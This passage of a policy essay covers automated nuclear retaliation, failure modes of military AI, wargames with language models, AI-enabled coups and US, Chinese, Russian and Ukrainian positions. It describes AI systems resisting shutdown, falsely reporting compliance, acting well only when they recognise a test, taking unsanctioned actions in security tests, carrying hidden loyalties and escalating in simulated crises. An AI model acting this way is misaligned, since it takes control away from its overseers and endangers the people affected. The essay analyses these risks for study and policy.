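The automated version also added a second public announcement by Putin, and public commitments can make a threat more credible by themselves. In the first survey, participants thought an accidental launch was about 13 percentage points more likely under the automated threat, which could also have made them more cautious. The MPs saw no significant difference in accident risk. People answering a survey also do not face the pressure of a real crisis or have the secret intelligence that a cabinet would.

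Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Even under the automated threat in the first survey, more than 40 per cent of participants supported crossing the line. The most worrying aspect is that the invader benefits in the scenario. Automation adds little to a threat to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country, because that threat is already fairly credible. It adds most to threats that would otherwise sound like bluffs, including an invader's threat against anyone who helps the victim.

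### Could a rival know that the automation is real?

The survey participants learned from intelligence agencies that the system was on. Real governments would rarely be so sure. Rivals could not inspect this software, just as they cannot inspect a drone's, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that most leaders are reluctant to give up personal control. A state could also bluff and get the same benefit without any risk of a false launch, so its rivals have good reason to be sceptical.

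A retaliation machine can still help deter a rival that is unsure whether it exists. Suppose the rival thinks that a human leader would retaliate with a probability of 20 per cent and a machine with 95 per cent, and that there is a 30 per cent chance that the machine is real. It would then put the overall probability of retaliation at 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 20, or 42.5 per cent, more than twice the figure for the leader alone. Evidence from intercepted messages or human sources could raise that estimate further. So could the character of the regime, because a dictator who distrusts the army might well prefer a machine.

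An override makes the threat of retaliation less credible. Any sensible government would want a way to stop a false launch, but a rival that suspects an override exists will expect the leader to use it. The surveys are consistent with this, since the effect on the public's willingness to back down was clear only when the scenario said that a computer would make the final decision, though the difference between the two surveys could also be chance.

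The worst outcome is a real automated retaliation system that the rival thinks is a bluff. Its owner then bears the risk of a false launch without deterring the rival, which may take the action that triggers the system.

### Does the logic extend to conventional weapons?

Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional threats to future research. Automation may have a weaker effect on these threats, because it helps most when carrying out a threat would ruin the state that made it, and many conventional threats don't carry that risk. China, for example, has little reason to doubt that Taiwan's leaders would try to sink an invasion fleet, because letting it land would be worse for them.

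The attacker also has less to lose. If it values the territory at 10 and its fleet at 20, the probability of losing the fleet must exceed 50 per cent to deter an attack, compared with 1 per cent in the nuclear example. A threat that leaves something to chance is therefore a weak deterrent unless the fighting could escalate to nuclear war.

Automation might add more credibility when an ally's willingness to fight is in doubt. If the United States placed drones in the Taiwan Strait that would attack any invasion fleet without further orders, China could no longer hope that an American president would decide to stay out. The drones would partly serve the same purpose as the garrison in West Berlin, but software would determine whether the United States entered a war with China. Players in the RAND wargame tried to send a similar signal with their autonomy settings.

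False alarms would do far less damage than with nuclear weapons, which is partly why Schwartz and Horowitz accept more autonomy in drones. But there would be many more chances for a false alarm. If an automated patrol boat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly opening fire each time it meets a rival's vessel, a fleet has a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistaken attack over 1,000 such meetings. A state whose rivals already expect it to fight would gain very little extra credibility by taking that risk.

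## Advanced AI that departs from its commanders' intent

An automated patrol boat, a Patriot missile battery or a machine built to retaliate that wrongly fires has followed its instructions, even if the people who wrote them never foresaw the result. Investigators can usually trace the accident to one of those instructions. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, do not program a model's behaviour as a set of rules. They train the model on huge amounts of text, reward it for answers and actions that score well, and find out what it will do mainly by watching it.

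Such a model can also do far more than a ship's gun. It can summarise intelligence, draft a plan of attack, schedule fuel deliveries and write software for the drones. Armies want it because it has so many uses, but for the same reason one fault could affect many decisions.

### Four kinds of failure

People tend to call any serious failure of military AI "rogue AI", but the failures have different causes and need different remedies.

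The simplest departure from commanders' intent is an error in unfamiliar conditions. Software that learned to recognise warships from photographs of the South China Sea may mistake an ice-covered trawler in the Barents Sea for a missile boat, even though its objective is correct. Testers can find the problem by trying the software in the Arctic, and engineers can usually reduce it by training the software on more examples.

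Software can also depart from its commanders' intent by pursuing a poorly chosen objective exactly as given. An army might set a logistics system to maximise the share of supply convoys that arrive on time. Convoys to units under fire are often late, so the system could raise its score by sending fewer of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this specification gaming, satisfying an instruction while violating the intention behind it. The best-known military example is hypothetical. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator because the operator's vetoes lowered its score. He later said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment.

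Grey and Segerie count specification gaming as a form of misalignment, but this section uses "misalignment" only for a system that has picked up an aim nobody gave it. For example, a command system might learn from thousands of simulated campaigns, in nearly all of which the side whose network survived did better. The system might come to treat the survival of its network as an aim in itself. If the government then agreed to a ceasefire and ordered the network to shut down, the system might delay or falsely report that it had complied. A capable system of this kind could also behave well whenever it recognised a test, so passing tests would be weaker evidence about it than about the ship-recognition software.

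Finally, a system can work perfectly but be controlled by too few people. For example, a defence minister who holds the command codes could order a drone force to surround parliament, and it would do so. Progress on the other three problems makes this one worse, because a perfectly reliable force obeys whoever has the codes.

### How an army could come to depend on a system it cannot overrule

The most serious argument about misalignment in armed forces starts with ordinary efficiency, and no machine rebels until the end:

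1. Armed forces hand planning, logistics and the sorting of intelligence to AI systems, because the systems are faster and eventually better than staff officers.
2. Staffs shrink and stop practising, so fewer people can do the work or recognise when a machine has done it badly.
3. Commanders see the war through the system's own reports and have little independent information with which to overrule it.
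4. The system turns out to have aims that differ from theirs.
5. It acts on those aims, and people cannot stop it in time.

The first step is well under way. Small staffs now use Maven for targeting, though people still make the decisions. Critch and Tsimerman's fictional scenario goes much further, with drone fleets on a scale that does not exist today. Human operators at first command the fleets remotely, then hand over almost all control because only AI can coordinate tens of millions of machines at once.

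The best evidence on the loss of skill comes from outside the armed forces. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in about 22 per cent of examinations, compared with 28 per cent before they started using it. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed, but the drop came within months. Armed forces have also given up skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it pointless, and resumed in 2015 because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites.

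The navy's example is encouraging because someone noticed and reversed the decision, but campaign planning would be harder to restore. If officers serve for 20 years and an army stops teaching them to plan by hand, half of those who learned the old way will have left after ten years, and the rest will be out of practice. Rebuilding the skill would take about as long, because armies have to train their own colonels and can't hire them from outside.

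This loss matters even if no system ever develops its own aims. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superhuman ability can cause this. If a cyberattack takes down the planning software and nobody remembers how to move a division without it, the army's commanders have lost control even though no one else has gained it.

The third step is plausible and already partly visible in software that shows a commander one target and filters out the rest. A commander who doubts a plan wants to check it against supplies, losses and the enemy's position, but a single system may provide all of that information. Independent reports are an old remedy. Napoleon sent trusted officers to inspect distant units and report directly to him, so that he did not depend on what his marshals chose to tell him.

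Reliance on one system also makes errors more likely to coincide, because copies of a model are more alike than human staffs are. Suppose each of 100 brigade staffs has a 1 per cent chance of making a disastrous misjudgement on a given day. If they err independently, the chance that all of them do so on the same day is effectively zero. If they all rely on copies of one model, and the copies always err together, the chance is 1 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the risk, because the brigades would face different situations and the copies would not always make the same error.

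The last two steps are forecasts. Models have taken covert and unauthorised actions, but no known model has kept a hidden aim for months or taken control of anything resembling an army. If each of the last three steps has a 30 per cent chance of happening once the steps before it have happened, the chance of all three is under 3 per cent. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the combined chance is about 22 per cent. Nobody has data that would show which estimate is closer, though either would be a large risk to accept with an army.

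### What evaluators can rule out

Some of the evidence on whether models act against their instructions comes from laboratory tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran frontier models as autonomous agents in simulated high-stakes jobs. They describe models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later events. Because these are case studies of invented situations, they show that models can do these things but give little indication of how often they do. Mislabelling would be a particular problem for an army that used one system to label intelligence reports and another to make plans based on those labels.

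In 2026 agents also exceeded their instructions on real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs of one model in a British government security test led to unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which models broke into other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

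Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. This is encouraging about how often such cases happen, but the relevant sample was much smaller, because only about 9 million of the transcripts had shown possible signs of internet access. The configuration error should also worry armed forces, because they constantly rehearse on the equipment they would fight with. The simulated attack at a Soviet radar site in 1978 reached real command centres in much the same way.

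Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some situations. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that it had missed severe pervasive misalignment in its models. It expected little harm from the context-dependent kind, partly because monitoring would probably catch it. But it conceded that this kind might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Both concessions matter a great deal for military use, because a company's testers can hardly reproduce the conditions of war.

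METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

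The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

The review is only partly reassuring for a defence ministry, because safety that depends on limited capability shrinks as models improve. It also depends on what people connect the models to. A model that can't break into a weapons network doesn't need to if its owner has already given it access.

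Better tests would help, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Outside review is at least possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. Armed forces could invite similar reviews if they were willing to let the reviewers into secret networks.

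### Language models in simulated crises

A model could depart from its commanders' intent without hiding anything, by being readier to escalate than they are. Rivera and colleagues (2024) looked for this by putting language models in charge of eight fictional countries. The five models they tried, now long obsolete, tended to build up arms and escalate, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between America and China. The models' broad approach was similar to the experts', but they were significantly more aggressive, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models also failed to respond to meaningful differences between opponents.

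Payne's own study ran longer games, in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. There were 21 games and 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was an accident.

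At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. In the exception, two copies of GPT-5.2 faced each other for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Threats of a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2.

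The models behaved quite differently from one another. The first three columns below give the share of each model's games in which it took the step, and the win rates leave out games against itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
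| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost to both rivals. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game. Someone who tested it only in games without a deadline would have judged it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne suspects that rewarding harmless answers in training raised the model's threshold for escalation but did not rule escalation out, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

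Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models made no concessions in roughly 650 actions during the tournament, even though eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to surrender. This may be the most practically important finding, because a staff that asked such a model for options in a crisis might never see a compromise on the list.

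The game's rules account for some of the violence. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Only a simultaneous all-out strike by both sides counted as mutual destruction, so a model facing defeat on the last turn had little to lose by using nuclear weapons, whereas a real government would risk losing its cities. The instructions also described one leader as having a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios the attacker was told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated under these conditions may just have been playing the game well.

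There were also no human players for comparison, and human players can also escalate. According to participants, Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that involved senior officials, ended in a massive nuclear exchange. Real leaders have avoided nuclear use since 1945, but their record is hard to compare with war game results because they were not trying to win a game.

Payne replies, correctly, that the framing cannot explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently with the same rules and leaders. Those differences are therefore more informative than the 95 per cent figure, which is very weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real crisis. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is also more informative, although the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may have contributed. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding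 and that newer models may behave differently. Developers have since replaced all three models.

A more convincing experiment would have serving officers play the same game and count a nuclear exchange as a loss for both sides. It would also test models as advisers to a human leader because, as Payne says, nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### Forces that cannot refuse an order

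Seizing a state by force has always taken many people, and some of them may refuse. In April 1961 four retired French generals took over Algiers to keep Algeria French. Conscripts who had heard President de Gaulle's broadcast on their transistor radios refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed.

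Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, a danger that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also raised. The paper describes three routes. A head of state could openly build military systems that answer to nobody else. An insider at a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which would stay inactive during testing and pass to every system built on that model. Or a small group could keep for itself an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

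A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to meet a refusal or be exposed. If it needs 1,000 soldiers and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning someone, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. If machines replace the soldiers and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. The calculation overstates the protection that soldiers provide because it assumes they decide independently. In practice they watch one another, and once most obey, the rest tend to follow. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese leadership removed him and sent the troops anyway.

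So soldiers' refusal to obey is an unreliable check, and soldiers also carry out most coups. A drone force that obeyed only lawful orders could make a country safer from its own generals. This is a good objection to treating human soldiers as guardians of democracy, but it assumes that the drones' software enforces the law and that nobody can secretly change it. A plotter who controls the updates can remove the restriction from every drone in one night, which is faster than persuading an army.

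Others point out that drones need people to fuel, repair and arm them, and that whoever seizes the capital needs civil servants to collect taxes and engineers to run the power stations. All of these workers can go on strike. For the near future, this is the strongest reason for doubt. It is weaker if AI takes over much of that work, and a strike may come too late to stop a coup that succeeds in two days. No major army is close to replacing most of its soldiers with machines, so the danger lies mainly in automating smaller forces that could decide a coup by themselves, such as a presidential guard.

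Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, independent audits for secret loyalties, and rules that keep any one person from controlling the most powerful systems. The first proposal is in tension with concerns about misalignment, because a force that can judge an order unlawful and refuse it can also refuse a lawful order by mistake. Its commanders would then have lost control of it because of a safeguard meant to prevent misuse.

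A lock would avoid giving the machine that judgement. For example, the drones could be unable to operate inside the country unless the president, the speaker of parliament and the chief justice all entered codes. This might suit the United States, which expects to fight its wars abroad, but Taiwan's drones would have to fight at home from the first hour, perhaps after an attack had killed the people with the codes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a significant human presence on the battlefield for other reasons. That would also leave some people able to refuse orders, but the states that most want autonomous weapons are often short of soldiers.

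### Testing and limited roles

Sceptics think most of this has little to do with how armed forces buy and use equipment. Militaries write requirements, test systems for years and train crews on them, and commanders are reluctant to give up their authority. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 also requires reviews of autonomous weapons. Most military AI is narrow, and software that recognises tanks, for example, does not make plans that it could conceal. There is also no publicly known case of a military system pursuing its own aims.

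The sceptics are largely right about the weapons in service now. Military testing is meant to catch bad objectives and errors in unfamiliar conditions, and when it fails, the cause is often human, as when the Army did not fully act on the Patriot's test results.

Testing is a much weaker safeguard against misalignment. A long run of trials without a failure is good evidence only if the system behaves in war as it did in the trials. If it can recognise a trial, even 3 million trials without a failure may be no evidence of how it will behave on the first day of a war.

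Limiting a system's role is a better safeguard, because it works even if nobody knows what goal the system is pursuing. A convoy scheduler with no link to any weapon could leave a brigade without fuel, but it could not open fire. An army can also buy its planning, intelligence and weapons software from different developers, so that a hidden fault in one model does not affect all three. This would be slower and more expensive, and officers would have to transfer some information between systems by hand.

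Those drawbacks make the limits hard to keep in wartime, and the Army's early limits on the Patriot's automatic mode did not last. In Iran, American forces reportedly used a language model for much more than scheduling convoys. Each new use may be sensible by itself, but the officers who approve it may not notice how much they depend on the system. They could find out fairly easily by switching it off for two days of a large exercise and seeing whether the brigades still get their fuel.

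## How governments describe the risk

Whether an army runs a test like that depends on what its government thinks could go wrong. Leaders of the United States, China and Britain all say that humans must stay in control of AI, but they worry about different failures. One may fear that a supplier will switch off the army's software, and another that a model will pursue its own aims. Three questions help to compare governments' positions: what could go wrong, who is responsible, and whether states should accept limits. Their weapons programmes help to check the answers, because a promise to give up something a government never wanted is weak evidence of restraint.

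### American policy and the commander's intent

The US government's fullest recent statement on the risk is the White House memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09. Most of the dangers it describes are caused by people. President Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He also accuses earlier administrations of slowing its adoption and making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. He wants to ensure that no company or enemy can disable a system that troops rely on, which is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

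The memorandum also requires the AI systems themselves to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. It is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and correct them as needed. That standard is sensible for a logistics program but loose for a weapon, because it sets no deadline for the correction. A drone that nobody can recall after launch could meet it if the navy using it reviewed mistaken attacks the next day and rewrote the software.

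The memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable, mainly for respecting the Constitution and the laws on privacy and civil liberties. The public summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, traces a chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier. This establishes who is to blame when an attack goes wrong, but does not ensure that the person understood the software or had time to intervene. In 2003, for example, an officer in an unbroken chain of command gave an order that accidentally released a Patriot missile.

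The memorandum puts no new limit on autonomous weapons and leaves the subject to the revised directive. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Presidential Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the revision could radically change the American approach. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service.

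Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and its "associated guidance". The guidance had forbidden using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of the new memorandum contains no such ban, though its classified annex may contain a similar rule. Congress endorsed the principle of requiring human action in late 2024, and the repeal does not mean that anyone plans to automate decisions to use nuclear weapons.

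American diplomats also argue that autonomy has benefits, which explains why they prefer the word "judgment" to "control". In papers for the UN expert group in 2018, they argued that a person can have one without the other. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. One Israeli officer described the work in Gaza in much the same way. The aim, on this view, is for the weapon to do what its commander intends, and a machine may be better at that than a person. An American paper from the same year on the technology's "humanitarian benefits" argued that software could notice civilians whom a soldier would miss, guide munitions more accurately and disarm those that found no target. A robot under fire could also hold back where a soldier would have to shoot in self-defence.

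Less human control sometimes serves human intentions better. For example, software in American F-16s takes over when a pilot has lost consciousness and is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several lives.

However, a commander's intention can change after launch, unlike a pilot's simple and constant wish not to hit the ground. An artillery shell flies for about a minute. A loitering munition that searches for two hours leaves 120 times as long for a ceasefire to begin or for a bus full of children to stop beside the target radar. The weapon would then carry out an intention its commander no longer has. The argument also covers only single strikes. Two forces can escalate together even if every weapon does what its commander intended.

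US spending is consistent with what US officials say about the risk. If the main danger is that rivals show no restraint, the United States has little reason to show restraint first. The Pentagon wants to spend far more on autonomous warfare, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks.

### China's five conditions

China's leaders warn about losing control of AI far more openly than Trump does, but the ban on autonomous weapons that China has proposed would cover almost nothing. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. China's paper for the talks that year defined the weapons by five features. China (2022) later used the same five to describe "unacceptable" systems, and a weapon must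 have all of them:

- It carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, called the 2018 version very narrow. The ban would not cover even an old-fashioned land mine, which kills without human control, cannot be called off and blows up whoever steps on it, because the mine does not learn. Nor would it cover the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone apparently looked for a particular kind of object.

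The law of war already forbids weapons that strike indiscriminately, and no general wants a weapon that is unpredictable and impossible to stop. China would therefore give up nothing it is likely to want, which makes it easy to endorse a binding treaty on such terms. *China's position on autonomous weapons* points out that China was endorsing one at the same time.

The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" systems, which stay under human control, comply with the law of war and can be suspended at any time by people. Many weapons fit neither description. The Israeli Harpy, for instance, attacks only radars, so it isn't indiscriminate, but nobody supervises its final dive. China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, and its paper doesn't make clear whether it could keep using them.

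Chinese officials have sometimes called for much stricter limits. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then the ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that states should "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur" and keep the ability to press a stop button. His statement would rule out many weapons that the five conditions allow. It is quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The statements in the memo are real, but MIRI, an American research institute that wants international limits on advanced AI, compiled them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had a reason to choose encouraging ones.

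Xi Jinping has spoken more generally about control of AI. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". At the White House on 24 September, he said that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi's statements could apply to a chatbot, a power grid or a missile, and he has not said publicly which weapons would violate the principle of human control.

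### The Qiushi essay

A more specific Chinese account of the danger appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing (2026) warns that automated command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement can quickly escalate a conflict. Qing also says that existing law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons and has gaps in its rules on responsibility for war crimes. Qing adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement in AI, they might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival.

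That passage covers escalation, responsibility and misalignment in a few lines, and it is much blunter than anything in the American memorandum. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The editors evidently stand by the passage, since they republished it eleven days later, including the warning about human survival, as Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

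Qing blames much of the trouble on unnamed "individual countries" that impose export controls, form exclusive clubs and treat everything as a matter of national security. Qing argues that this has destroyed trust between the major powers and made cooperation on military AI harder. The unnamed target is obviously the United States, which Zhong (2026) had openly named in July in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the journal's website. OpenAI's models had just escaped from a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong presented the incident as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety. OpenAI is an American company, but it disclosed the incident, so the comparison may partly reflect which country's companies publish their failures.

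Each government therefore blames the danger largely on the other. The United States complains that China uses autonomous technology without enough oversight, while China complains that the United States puts profit and dominance before safety, and both complaints could be right.

Qing's recommendations are milder than the essay's warnings. Qing says governments should set firm safety limits, keep AI under human control and hold a long-term dialogue on restraining autonomous weapons, but should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is a reasonable way for rivals to start cooperating, and a convenient one for a government that doesn't want to discuss its weapons yet. Qing doesn't call for slowing AI down. The essay lists the faster deployment of autonomous platforms among the dangers but doesn't mention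 China's own, which include the uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles in Beijing's military parade of September 2025.

### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

The firmest understanding between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. China's account of the meeting contained the same commitment.

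A promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons covers less than it seems to. A president who has six minutes to respond and relies on software that has misread a radar still makes the decision. Even the Soviet Perimeter system might have met this standard, since a person probably made the final decision. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to early-warning software. In May 2024 an American official urged Russia and China to make a similar commitment. Xi's statement that November was narrower, and Russia had made no such commitment.

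The talks broadened under Trump. In May 2026 he and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, Tsinghua University, June 2026). At the Washington summit in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

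If a patrol boat fired by mistake, its government could use such a channel to admit the error before the rival decided how to respond. But people have to use the channel, so it would help in a crisis that lasts hours and hardly at all in an automated exchange of fire that lasts seconds. It would also depend on armed forces reporting their own accidents, which they are usually reluctant to do.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave a fair explanation of why the summit did not go further. She told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump had stressed the competition that month, saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

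The most ambitious understanding followed the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on the television channel CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his words. He gave three versions of the agreement, and they would cover very different things:

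| Version of the agreement | One drone's attack on a vehicle | A clash between patrol boats | An invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans take part in any military decision that AI makes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI is not autonomous in "major military actions" | Probably not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Nobody launches a "major military operation" without a human | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

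The broad version would prohibit the automatic missile defences on both countries' warships, so neither leader can have meant it literally. The narrow version would prohibit something hardly any government would want to do, because no leader is likely to let software start an invasion. It might still help against automated retaliation, but it would not cover the most plausible route to an accidental war, in which a small clash that nobody launched as an operation grows into a major one. Bessent did not define "major" or say what counts as involvement, and an officer who approves an AI system's war plan without reading it is also involved.

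China's own account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is a proposal, not an agreement, and there is no mention of military decisions.

That omission does not prove Bessent wrong, because governments often leave sensitive points out of such summaries. Trump also said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. He had rejected global AI regulation the day before, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but a president can oppose worldwide rules and still want a bargain with one rival. The evidence for the bargain is mainly Bessent's recollection in a television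 interview, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same commitment. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish it again.

### Russia's case for national discretion

Russia accepts that humans should control weapons but insists that each state should decide how. In papers for the UN talks, its diplomats have argued that the existing law of war is sufficient and that direct control of a weapon is only one form of human control. They place responsibility on whoever programs the weapon or orders its use. They put the most emphasis on the harm regulation could do, arguing that it is hard to restrict military autonomy without also restricting civilian robots and software. They have also said that autonomy can reduce human error.

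Russia has consistently opposed limits on autonomous weapons. In April 2018 it rejected negotiations on a new treaty, as did the United States, Britain, France and Israel, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It then insisted on shortening the 2019 expert talks from ten days to seven, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

This position is sensible in part, because a ship's gun and a long-range drone need different kinds of supervision. The United States makes much the same point about human judgment. But if each state decides for itself what control means, other states learn nothing from its promise to maintain it. It is hard to think of a weapon that would fail such a standard. Russia could maintain that people controlled even the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because someone had chosen where to send it and what it should look for.

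### Ukraine's case from necessity

Ukraine's leaders want international rules on autonomous weapons but are also developing them. Volodymyr Zelensky warned the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that drones would soon attack people and infrastructure with no human involved except the few who controlled the AI. He said global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In early 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, then his minister for digital technology, called fully autonomous attack drones a logical and inevitable next step and said Ukraine was doing a lot of research on them.

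The two positions are compatible, because a country can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody and still refuse to follow it alone while a larger army is invading. On this account, Russia is responsible for the danger because it started the war and uses such drones itself. Ukraine reasoned the same way about land mines in 2025, when it moved to stop applying the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. It had joined that treaty in peacetime, and Russia never had. This precedent suggests that a country might also abandon a treaty on autonomous weapons if it were invaded by one that had not signed.

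Necessity justifies only what the war requires. That may include drones that search an empty stretch of the front, but hardly their use near towns. The justification would also end with the war, but the software would still exist, and so would companies looking for foreign buyers.

### Calls for common rules

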